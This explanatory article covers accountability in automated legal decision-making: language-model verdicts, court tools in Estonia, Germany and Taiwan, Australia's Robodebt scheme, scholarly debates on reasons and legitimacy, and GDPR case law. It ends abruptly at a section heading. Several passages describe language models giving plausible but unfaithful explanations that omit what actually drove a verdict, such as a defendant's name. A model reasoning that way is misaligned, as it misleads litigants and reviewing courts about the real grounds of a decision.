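# Accountability and Transparency of Automated Normative Reasoning in Law

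## What automated normative reasoning in law is

Automated normative reasoning in law is the use of software to reach conclusions about what a person may do, must do, owes or deserves under legal rules. This includes conclusions in drafts and recommendations, even when a judge or official makes the final decision. Courts have long used computers to store files and search case law. Some now use them to draft rulings, to sort claims for a judge and, in a few procedures, to issue orders that creditors can enforce. The most capable of these systems are language models, which learn from large collections of text how to continue a passage piece by piece. Nobody can directly read the reasoning inside these models.

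### Judgments, predictions and search results

A normative judgment is a conclusion about what a rule permits, requires or forbids, or about what someone owes or deserves. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) defines normative reasoning as reasoning with obligation, permission and prohibition, and contrasts it with epistemic reasoning, which concerns what someone knows or believes. English often uses the same word for both. "She must be an expert" expresses confidence about a fact, while "she must submit the assignment" states a duty. The first statement is wrong if she turns out to be a fraud, but the duty in the second still applies if she never submits the assignment, and she has breached it.

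The logic of duties has its own simple rules. For example, someone who is required to answer a question is also permitted to answer it. Ozeki and colleagues found that even the best models they tested were often inconsistent on this step from obligation to permission.

Search results and predictions can be mistaken for judgments. A search result shows what a text contains, such as a statute's threshold of 28 grams. A prediction is an estimate of what a court will do, for instance that judges in a given district convict in eight out of ten similar cases. The Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) keeps a public catalogue of court technology with separate categories for document search, outcome prediction and decision support. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools. Of the 51 added in 2025, 33 offer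 decision support, 9 search documents and 2 predict outcomes, though many tools fall into two categories.

A system can accurately predict a court's decisions from facts that could not legally justify them. For example, the judge's name or the defendant's postcode may help predict a verdict, but neither has any bearing on guilt. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a system can judge cases. For this reason, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of one language model on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ranks appropriate legal reasoning above predictive accuracy. It counts reasoning as appropriate if it rests on the facts of the case and applies the relevant treaty articles to them as the court's case law does. On this view, a wrong prediction may only mean that the case was ambiguous or the file was incomplete.

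### Facts, rules, exceptions and discretion

A dispute over late rent shows how the parts of legal reasoning fit together. A lease obliges a tenant to pay by the first of the month (the rule), and she pays on the fifth (the fact). The lease excuses delays caused by a bank (an exception), so somebody has to find out why she was late. If the bank did not cause the delay, a court may still have power to reduce an unreasonable penalty (discretion), and calculation cannot settle what "unreasonable" means.

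Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, describe a judge's work under four headings that law students learn: issue, rule, application and conclusion. They use the scheme only to organize their discussion, and note that it has no heading for the facts, although establishing facts takes up much of any trial. To find the rule, a judge must identify the version in force when the events happened, check whether a constitution or treaty overrides it, and determine whether a special law displaces the general one. For example, a consumer protection act may displace ordinary sales law, but only if the buyer counts as a consumer, which is itself a legal question. A judge also cannot refuse to rule because the matter is unclear. When the evidence is insufficient, rules on the burden of proof determine who loses. Linna and Linna warn that a system that decides on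 weak evidence without applying those rules ignores a fundamental part of procedural justice.

### The case of the 47 grams

One invented criminal case involves most of these difficulties. It is one of 92 cases that JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz generated with the language model Claude 4.5 Opus for a five-day project at the end of the ARENA training programme.

Police search Steven Brooks's apartment under a warrant and find 47 grams of cocaine. The prosecution charges him with possession with intent to distribute. In his jurisdiction, possessing more than 28 grams creates a rebuttable presumption of intent to distribute, which means the court assumes intent unless the evidence rebuts it. The prosecution also argues that the quantity is too large for personal use and that distribution paraphernalia in the apartment points to sales. Brooks replies that the cocaine was for himself. He says that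 his supplier offered a significant discount for bulk, and that after years of use he has a high tolerance and takes an estimated 3 to 4 grams a day.

At that rate, 47 grams would last him 12 to 16 days. The 28-gram threshold is seven to nine days' supply, so a man with his habit would trigger the presumption by buying enough for a little over a week. That helps Brooks if the court believes his own estimate of how much he uses.

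A judge who tries the case has to settle several questions, and ought to be able to explain the answer to each:

1. Did Brooks possess the cocaine? His own account concedes that he did.
2. Does the presumption apply? On the agreed weight it does, because 47 grams exceeds 28.
3. What must Brooks do to rebut it? He may have to point to some evidence of personal use, or he may have to persuade the court. The word "rebuttable" leaves this open, and in a criminal trial the answer has to fit with the prosecution's burden of proving guilt.
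4. Does his explanation meet that standard, given the paraphernalia, the discount and his claimed consumption?
5. If it does, has the prosecution proved intent in some other way? If it has not, does a conviction for simple possession remain open?

The weight of the drugs is a fact, and the threshold is a rule. The third question is a question of law. The fourth requires the court to assess credibility, and two careful judges might differ on it. If the court announced only "guilty", Brooks could not tell whether it disbelieved his account of his habit or believed him but thought the habit irrelevant.

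The synthetic version simplifies all this. The model has to answer "guilty" or "innocent", so it cannot convict on the lesser offence. JeaniceK and colleagues chose "innocent" over "not guilty" because the model handles it as a single unit of text, but a criminal court that acquits does not usually declare the defendant innocent.

### Deciding, recommending and drafting

Software can play three roles in such a judgment. It can decide, meaning that its output takes legal effect without a person reaching the conclusion first. It can recommend a classification or an outcome, which a person then adopts or rejects. It can also draft the text of a person's decision.

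Estonia has the best-known example of software that decides, and press reports have often described it wrongly. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the country was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and denied that any such project had existed. The ministry did plan to automate the national order for payment procedure, a simple way to recover debts in a few well-defined steps, which then handled about half of all civil cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's country profile *Estonia* (2026) describes the resulting system as of March 2026. Creditors with claims of up to €8,000 apply through the state's electronic filing system, and a computer generates payment orders from the information that the parties supply. The orders are enforceable as judgments.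 Staff at one county court still control some functions, such as checking jurisdiction and making sure that the debtor receives the papers.

Estonia's expedited payment order procedure suits only claims that need little judgment. A lender can use it if the debtor raises no substantial objection, whereas in an ordinary civil case a judge assesses evidence. *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, from the public broadcaster ERR News, reports that judges came to regard the procedure as unsuitable for consumer credit because many lenders were not following the rules on responsible lending. The chair of the Tallinn Administrative Court said in ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims* that Estonian courts do not use AI to draft decisions. CEPEJ knows of no system in its catalogue that makes fully automated decisions without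 any human supervision.

Germany has an example of a system that recommends. Thousands of car owners there sued manufacturers over manipulated diesel emissions, and many of their claims were very similar. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes OLGA, a digital assistant that helps judges at the Stuttgart Court of Appeal classify and handle these cases. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), a February 2026 list of CEPEJ's tools, lists OLGA as functional. Classifying a case is a modest kind of recommendation, but it can matter a good deal if it determines which arguments a judge thinks of first.

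Drafting tools vary more in how they are built. The Frankfurt District Court developed FRIDA for traffic offences. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Germany* (2026), it uses fixed search criteria to extract procedural details from the electronic file and helps judges assemble documents from ready-made text blocks. Frankfurt has also trialled FraUKe, a tool for mass claims, which press reports link to airline passengers seeking compensation. According to a paper from the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landtag NRW), FraUKe can analyse pleadings and suggest text blocks for judgments.

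In August 2023 the Taipei Times (2023) reported that Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, the branch of government that runs the courts, had trained a language model called MT5 on rulings from 1996 to 2021 to draft documents in drunk-driving and fraud-assistance cases. *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, says judges would still determine the facts, the law and the sentence, and could alter or reject the draft. The Judicial Yuan has since suspended the system.

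A tool's label does not determine its role. The Bulgarian tool in the CEPEJ catalogue, for example, both predicts outcomes and drafts judicial acts. A draft usually contains a conclusion, so if the judge in the Brooks case signed a fluent two-page draft ending in a conviction after only a glance, the software would in effect have decided the case.

### Accountability and the sources of opacity

Accountability is a relation with five parts. An actor, who made a decision or is responsible for it, owes an explanation to a forum. The forum can question the explanation and pass judgment on it, and the actor may then face consequences. If a trial judge convicts Brooks and Brooks appeals, the trial judge is the actor and the appeal court is the forum. The explanation is the judge's written reasons, which judges in many legal systems have a duty to give. The appeal court decides whether those reasons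 hold, and it can quash the conviction.

Software divides the actor's role among several parties. A court administration chose the tool, a developer trained the model, someone wrote the instructions that accompany each case, and a judge accepted the output. Each can explain only a part. The software itself cannot be the actor, because a forum cannot discipline or fine a program, so a person or body has to answer for every output. Taiwanese lawyers raised this point before the drafting system went into use. The Taipei Times (2023) reported in September that the Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and other groups wanted the Judicial Yuan to tell the public how the software would assist judges and what would prevent erroneous or biased rulings.

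Transparency means that those entitled to check a decision can get the information they need to understand it. Contestation, the affected person's ability to challenge the decision, depends on transparency. In Estonia, a debtor receives notice that an expedited procedure is under way, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice observes that the official description does not expressly mention that software produces the initial decision. A debtor who does not know this is unlikely to ask whether the software made a mistake.

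Opacity, the lack of such information, has at least three sources, which call for different remedies. One is secrecy, when a company or court withholds the code, the training data or the instructions. A disclosure order can remedy that. Another is a lack of expertise. Even if a court published every search rule in a tool like FRIDA, most defendants would be unable to follow the code, but an expert could explain it to them.

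The complexity of learned models is a harder problem, because neither disclosure nor ordinary expertise removes it. Developers build a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it continues text well enough, rather than by writing its rules. The main model that JeaniceK and colleagues tested on the Brooks case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, has about eight billion parameters, and anyone may download them all. An engineer who had them could reproduce every step of the calculation and still be unable to tell, from the numbers alone, why the model answered "guilty".

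### How a language model turns a case file into a verdict

Suppose a clerk gives this model the Brooks file and instructs it to assist a judge. A separate program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. In a model of this size, each list has 4,096 entries.

These lists pass through 32 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the numbers at the word "threshold" can reflect the "28 grams" before it. A network in the same layer then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They depend on the file, unlike the parameters, which are the same for every case.

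After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

When the text has reached the point where the verdict belongs, two of these scores matter most. If d is the logit for "innocent" minus the logit for "guilty", the formula gives

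p(innocent) / p(guilty) = e^d

A difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "innocent", and a negative difference favours "guilty". These are the odds of one word rather than the other coming next in a text, and nothing in the arithmetic connects them with proof beyond reasonable doubt or any other legal standard.

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a passage of text that works through the problem, before they give a verdict. For Brooks, such a passage might restate the charge, compare 47 grams with 28, weigh the paraphernalia against his explanation and reach a conclusion. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so the written reasoning can influence the verdict. Chance also plays a part, since a different word early on may lead to a different argument. JeaniceK and colleagues ran each of their 92 cases ten times,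 using the same file every time, and in 18 cases the minority verdict came up at least three times.

A chain of thought looks like a judge's reasons partly because people ask models to write that way. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal chains of thought, instructed models to name the statute, precedent, clause or legal test they relied on. The paper acknowledges that this instruction is part of the reason the models almost always cited authorities.

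### Convincing reasons and actual causes

A model's explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose the model writes that Brooks is guilty because he held far more than 28 grams and nothing supports his estimate of his own consumption. Most lawyers would find this plausible. If a tester changes only the defendant's name and the verdict flips, the explanation is still plausible but was not faithful, because it left out the name, which helped to produce the verdict.

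The other distinction is between justification and causal explanation. A justification gives reasons that show a decision to be legally right, whether or not they caused it. A causal explanation identifies what did. In the imagined test, the true causal explanation includes the defendant's name, which cannot justify a decision. Conversely, a judge may reach a result on a hunch and then find sound legal grounds for it. Appeal courts mostly review the grounds rather than the hunch, partly because they have no means of examining the hunch.

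Some of those means exist for software. A tester can have a model decide the same case a thousand times with one fact altered and no memory of earlier runs, which is impossible with a judge. Researchers have also altered and cut sentences in the model's reasoning about Brooks to see whether the verdict changes. A causal account obtained this way still needs a legal assessment. If the verdict depended on the 47 grams, the tester has found a cause that the law recognises, but still has to establish whether the model applied the presumption correctly.

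## Why a legal judgment needs reasons that can be challenged

Written reasons for a legal judgment let the losing party decide whether to appeal and on what grounds, and they let a higher court review the decision. They also commit the decision-maker to treating similar cases alike, and show the people involved that somebody considered their side. Software can now write text that looks like reasons at almost no cost, and lawyers disagree about how many of these purposes such text can serve. The main dispute is whether the reasons only have to be good or must also be what led to the decision.

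### What reasons do

To appeal against Steven Brooks's conviction, his lawyer has to identify a mistake. If the court held that Brooks had to persuade it that the cocaine was for his own use, she can argue that he only had to point to some evidence of this. If the court gave no reasons, she has to guess which issue he lost on. Now suppose that software drafted the judgment and gave the reason that nobody uses 4 grams a day, but the model's output actually depended on the neighbourhood where Brooks lives. She may spend the whole appeal on his tolerance for cocaine, win a retrial, and lose again because of the same undisclosed factor.

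A court that reviews a decision without reasons can only defer to it or decide the case again. If the stated reasons played no part in the decision, the reviewing court ends up approving an argument that nobody relied on. This may do no harm when the law allows only one outcome, because that outcome is right however the lower court reached it. It matters more where the law leaves a choice, such as whom to believe or how long a sentence to impose, because several outcomes may be defensible and a court can choose among them for good or bad reasons.

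Reasons also limit how a court can decide later cases. A court that acquits Brooks because a heavy user may well keep two weeks' supply has to acquit the next heavy user on the same evidence, or explain what is different. Without reasons, nobody can tell which later cases are similar. If software publishes a reason that did not determine its decision, lawyers will still rely on that reason when they advise clients, while the software goes on deciding cases on some other basis.

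Finally, reasons show people that someone heard them. *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023) treats adequate reasons as part of respecting people's agency. A court that discusses Brooks's bulk discount, even to reject it, treats him as someone with a case to make, unlike a court that gives only a verdict. If software decides the outcome on other grounds and then writes a paragraph about the discount, Brooks will think he was heard when he wasn't. In one respect this is worse than saying nothing about the discount, because he has no obvious cause to complain.

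Legal scholars disagree about how well automation fits these purposes. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021), by the American law professor Bernard Bell, identifies three norms of administrative law that artificial intelligence strains: officials should judge people individually by criteria announced beforehand, regulations should be a rational means to some end, and outsiders should be able to review decisions. By contrast, Coglianese's *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) argues that a highly automated state might readily meet the established principles, and even do better than human officials. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, points out that existing mechanisms for controlling public power, including the duty to give reasons, developed around human decision-makers.

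### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did great harm with a very simple program. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian regulator APRA of the later public inquiry. As The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* (2023) explains, the system compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight.

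The comparison relied on income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an annual total does not show that. Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. She truthfully reports no income while she is out of work and receives 13 × 500 = A$6,500, all of which is rightly hers. Averaging turns her A$26,000 in wages into A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year:

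benefit per fortnight = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75

alleged debt = 13 × (500 − 75) = A$5,525

She owes nothing. The method works for people with steady pay but goes wrong for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits at times.

The department lacked a fact that the legal rule required and used an assumption instead. Recipients then had to prove the assumption wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

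*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them to repay almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims.

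Community Legal Centres Australia mentions numerous appeals in which the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down income averaging. But the department kept averaging other people's incomes, so the reasons given in one case did not help the next person. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government only announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful that same year. In 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero and settled a class action, which cost A$1.2 billion according to The New Daily (2023).

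The state paid, but establishing which individuals were responsible took much longer. The Royal Commission began work in August 2022, heard 115 witnesses, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), a sealed chapter recommended referring several people for civil or criminal prosecution. Holmes did not publish their names, so victims could not identify them from the published report.

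All of this happened with a simple rule, not a neural network. The core of the rule was one division and one comparison, which any accountant could have checked. But a recipient who did not know that the department had averaged her wages had no way to find the mistake. If every notice had set out the calculation, many more people could have challenged their debts. The decisions would still have been unlawful, because a faithful explanation can help a person contest a decision but cannot make it right.

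### The syntax monster

Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judges would be deficient even if they never got a case wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict share prices from the movements of particles, and Afrouzi makes one of them a judge. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings because the state of every particle in the universe implies that a human judge would have printed those words. Afrouzi also imagines a "syntax monster", which predicts each judgment word for word from statistical patterns in other texts.

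Both creatures reach the right outcome. But if Tom asks why he should pay, he wants to know what rule or principle obliges him, and they can only tell him about particles or word patterns. Human judges can give equally useless answers. Afrouzi mentions evidence that judges who have missed lunch hand down harsher sentences. Hunger may explain a sentence, but a judge could not expect anyone to accept it as her reason. An economist could still publish the monster's market forecasts, because economic forecasts rest on causes and correlations.

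Afrouzi then claims that every data-driven AI system is in the monster's position. Such a system predicts what people would regard as correct. Better data makes its predictions more accurate but does not turn them into decisions based on rules. Afrouzi's objection would therefore apply even to a transparent system whose actual grounds anyone could read.

Language models do give legal reasons, often good ones. The law professor Eugene Volokh asks only that an AI judge offer reasons supporting its decision, and deliberately does not ask it to explain why it reached that decision. Afrouzi answers that if a court based a ruling on the positions of the planets, Tom could reasonably refuse to pay even if an onlooker wrote a sound justification for it. He adds that in hard cases several outcomes may be justifiable and none is right in advance, so the outcome is right partly because it was decided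 on the basis of reasons. A human judge could review every machine decision from scratch, but then the machine would save no work.

Juries are a problem for this argument because they give no reasons and deliberate in secret. Afrouzi calls this objection powerful. He suggests two possible replies, that juries only find facts and that each juror has reasons even though the jury states none. He is not sure that either reply works, and concedes that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries.

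Afrouzi's standard is also very low. A court meets it by pointing to a rule, even one it applies mechanically, and he presents this as a minimum that does not guarantee a justified decision. Robodebt would arguably pass, since the department could point to its own policy of averaging incomes. He says that his argument is also grounds to condemn payment orders that judges copy from software. That seems doubtful when the software applies rules that people wrote, as it can in a simple debt procedure, because the rule then does produce the result.

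The weakest step in the argument is inferring how a system decides from how developers train it. A model that learns to predict legal text might do so partly by comparing 47 grams with 28 and applying the presumption. Afrouzi could answer that the model makes the comparison because this improves its predictions, not because the law requires it. Researchers can test whether a model makes the comparison, but no experiment would settle that disagreement, because it is about what it means to follow a rule.

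### The universal inscrutability argument

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (Slosser and Olsen, 2025) defends the opposite position, the universal inscrutability argument. Nobody knows in mechanistic detail how a human brain or a language model reaches a legal decision, and the law has never treated this ignorance about the brain as a reason to stop people from deciding cases. When a local authority refuses to compensate a parent who stays at home with a sick child, it has to cite the statute, set out the facts and explain why the illness does not count as serious, but it does not have to describe what happened in the caseworker's brain. Slosser and Olsen conclude that if a machine can supply reasons as good as a human's, the law should require nothing more.

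One proposal is to judge the machine's explanations by something like a Turing test, which a machine passes when readers cannot tell its work from a person's. But such a test mostly measures plausibility, and readers who would miss a mistake in a human's reasons will also miss it in a machine's.

In a passage that Slosser and Olsen quote, Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, meaning the considerations an official actually took into account, rather than with neurons. They argue that people ask one another for these reasons all the time and examine decisions in light of the answers, so in this respect humans are not black boxes. Slosser and Olsen respond that motives are hidden in the mind too, and may have nothing to do with what legally justifies a decision. In their view, the law requires the institution's reasons, so an official who explains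 a refusal has to reconstruct the authority's grounds, whatever she privately thought. They add that people tend to invent flattering explanations for their own behaviour, which is one reason legal systems demand reviewable reasons.

Afrouzi thinks the comparison with brains mixes up two levels of description. In his view, a neuron firing corresponds to an electric current in a chip, while the statistics a program computes correspond to a judge's conscious reasoning, which can contain rules and principles. He relies on the claim that algorithms reduce to activity in circuits but mental phenomena do not reduce to brain activity. He calls this a widespread consensus, but philosophers still argue about it.

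Sarid and Ben-Zvi object only to algorithms whose predictions nobody can verify independently when they receive them. A face-matching program may be just as complex, but an official can check its answer by looking at the photograph. They also accept that efficiency may sometimes outweigh the loss of reasons in an individual case. They worry more about the accumulation of such cases. The sociologist Max Weber described modern history as a "disenchantment" of the world, in which people came to understand more and more of what happened to them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear that governing by predictions people cannot understand could reverse this, even if the predictions are accurate.

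### Questions, sanctions and hidden causes

Two practical differences between people and software count against the universal inscrutability argument. People can answer questions about what they did, and they can face consequences for lying. The Robodebt inquiry spent 303 hours questioning witnesses and, as The New Daily reports, heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. No analysis of the software could have revealed that. When a language model is asked to explain an earlier answer, it writes new text and faces no penalty if that text is wrong. Experiments have shown that such explanations may leave out what drove the answer.

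This point is stronger for officials than for judges, because litigants normally cannot cross-examine a judge about how she reached a verdict. Defenders of the universal inscrutability argument can also point out that an institution remains answerable for a decision whether a person or software drafted it. To answer honestly, though, the institution has to find out enough about its software.

Slosser and Olsen write that what matters is "the quality of the justificatory reasons, and only that". This is harder to defend when a decision has a cause that the law forbids. Suppose two systems write identical, legally sound reasons for convicting Brooks, but the second would have acquitted him if his name had suggested a different race. Read strictly, their view makes the two convictions equally acceptable. A legal system that prohibits racial discrimination cannot treat them as equal, because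 race helped to produce the second.

Slosser and Olsen partly answer this problem by calling for institutions robust enough to guard against persuasive but false explanations. An institution could look for discrimination by comparing outcomes across many cases, without inspecting the model's internals. But it would still need causal evidence about which features of a case change the result. The example shows that good reasons are not always sufficient, but it does not show that anyone must understand a system's internal workings.

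### Judges who are unsure of the law

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that a conscientious human judge can explain why she decided as she did, which critics of AI judges often assume. Cox calls an explanation "aligned" if its justification matches how the decision-maker reached the decision. Concealed prejudice can cause a mismatch, but Cox finds that normative uncertainty can also cause one in honest judges. Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do, and it can remain even when all the facts are clear.

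In the Brooks case, suppose the judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that Brooks must persuade the court, and 40 per cent likely that he need only point to some evidence. Suppose also that the choice between these readings decides the case, and that she considers a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The expected harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4 under the stricter reading and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 under the lenient one. She sensibly adopts the lenient reading, although she thinks it is probably wrong. In her written opinion, she will most likely argue that the lenient reading is correct, and will not mention the weighing of risks that led her to it.

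Cox concludes that requiring an aligned explanation gives no reason to prefer a human judge, even a well-behaved one, to a machine. Her point has less force where the law has a rule for handling doubt. In some legal systems, courts must resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and a judge there can state her uncertainty openly.

Normative uncertainty also weakens a common argument for machines, that people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Developers usually have to give a system its objectives in advance, so somebody must already know which decisions are better. If they build in the stricter reading because it is 60 per cent likely to be right, the system will apply it however serious the consequences of a mistake. Cox says that choosing an answer this way ignores the stakes and violates dominance, the principle that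 one should not choose an option if another is at least as good on every view one takes seriously and better on some. She warns that it is dangerous to build Hercules, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, into a machine if you are uncertain what he should do.

### Explanations that help people object

European law treats the right to an explanation as a means of contesting decisions, but Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) find in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the law does not specify why contestation is valuable. Theories of procedural justice offer different answers. In utilitarian theories, contestation is valuable because it corrects errors. In one rights-based theory, it is valuable as a way of respecting litigants as rational, autonomous agents, whether or not it changes the result. Relational theories also value respect, but are based on a view of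 litigants as social beings whose dignity depends on how others treat them.

These theories matter when a court chooses a tool. One choice is between general and specific explanations. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict the outcome of a case but cannot explain a particular prediction, so it gives users only a general description. Brazil's INACIA sorts cases into "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" and "inconclusive", and gives reasons for each classification. INACIA's reasons are more useful to a litigant, provided they are true. Because a language model writes them, the court also has to decide whether a plausible approximation is acceptable or the explanation must be faithful. Finally, the court has to decide whether to accept a less accurate system because it is easier to interpret.

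If contestation matters only because it corrects errors, a rough explanation may be good enough when it exposes most mistakes, and accuracy may outweigh interpretability. But if contestation matters as a form of respect, a court can hardly give a litigant a false explanation because it is convenient. Metikoš and Van Domselaar favour a relational approach because it focuses on whether the right to an explanation works in practice. Robodebt supports this focus, since a chance to reply was little use to a recipient too distressed to answer the letter.

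### Whether transparency would be enough

Avery (2026) argues in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* that a problem might remain even if everyone could see how a system reached its decisions. He counts transparency among the "easy" problems, a term he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. By "easy" he means that people know what a solution would involve, such as process logs and disclosure duties, though achieving it may be expensive or difficult. The "hard" problem is whether law made by a machine can have the same legitimacy as law made by people.

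Avery describes a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. A system processes her statement, applies the rules perfectly and returns a correct written decision. In his view, someone was also supposed to listen to her, interpret her arguments and take responsibility for the answer. By this standard, it matters how a judge uses AI. Avery recounts that Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and put the paragraph in a judgment. Birss said he already knew the answer. He could therefore vouch for text he had not written, whereas a judge who approves a draft without forming a view of the case cannot.

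Avery also appeals to public opinion. In one of his studies, participants read about a court that ruled on the use of a park. The court worked alone in one version, used AI for research in another, and in a third delegated the research and drafting to AI and merely approved the result. The ruling was identical in all three. Avery argues from such evidence that law loses perceived authority when machines write it. But opinions may change as the technology becomes familiar. A legal positivist, who holds that law is valid if it comes from an authorized procedure, could also object that a judge's signature is enough. Avery replies that the signature establishes validity but does not explain why the people whom the law governs should regard it as legitimate.

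### What an auditor would have to show

Suppose software drafted Brooks's conviction and a judge signed it. Slosser and Olsen's standard is the easiest to audit, because an auditor needs only the judgment and the case file. To search for hidden causes, the auditor needs permission to run altered versions of the case through the software. Under Afrouzi's and Avery's standards, the auditor has to examine the judge's part in the decision, and access to the software can't replace that. The table gives an example of suitable evidence for each position.

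| Position | What the auditor has to show | Evidence in the Brooks case |
|---|---|---|
| Afrouzi | A person decided the case on legal grounds, since a data-driven system cannot | The judge recorded a view on each legal question before opening the draft |
| Slosser and Olsen | The reasons justify the result as well as a competent human's would | Reviewers who do not know the author find the facts, the rule and the link between them sound |
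| Sarid and Ben-Zvi | The stated considerations actually counted, or someone can verify the output independently | The verdict responds when a tester changes the facts on which the reasons rely |
| The objection from hidden causes | No forbidden factor affects the result | The verdict stays the same when only the defendant's name changes |
| Metikoš and Van Domselaar | The litigant can use the explanation to contest the decision | In a trial run, a defence lawyer finds a deliberate error with the help of the explanation |
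| Cox | The designers dealt openly with uncertainty about the law and the cost of mistakes | A record shows who chose the reading of "rebuttable", how sure they were and what they did about the risk of error |
| Avery | A responsible person heard the parties and stands behind the reasons | The judge heard Brooks's account and can explain, without the draft, why it failed |

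## What courts and statutes require

Anyone who uses software to make legal decisions must comply with duties set by legislatures and courts. In the European Union, people subject to automated decisions have a right to learn how the software used their data. A separate EU statute, the AI Act, imposes duties on companies that build tools for courts and on the courts that use them, though legislators have postponed most of these duties until December 2027. Courts in the United States and South Africa have instead relied on general principles such as due process and the right to a hearing.

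### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

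The word "solely" seems to leave an easy way around the rule. One company could calculate a score by computer and another could make the formal decision, so that neither made an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) considered this arrangement in *SCHUFA*, case C-634/21.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements it had taken into account or how it had weighted them. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

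The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Its main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally does not have the information. The court added that Article 22 prohibits such decisions even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the article's exceptions, and the German court had to determine whether German law provided one.

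A litigant could use this reasoning against a court whose judges adopt a tool's recommendation in nearly every case. The argument is weaker if the court runs the tool itself, because the court then has the information it would otherwise lack. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that judges defer to the tool, since a judge who works through each file without it may reach the same answers.

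The GDPR does not cover criminal prosecutions, which fall under a separate EU directive on data processing by police and criminal justice authorities. Like the GDPR, the directive restricts solely automated decisions, but its right of access does not include information about the logic involved. The GDPR does apply to courts in civil cases, but data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant has to seek a remedy within the court system.

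### What "meaningful information" means

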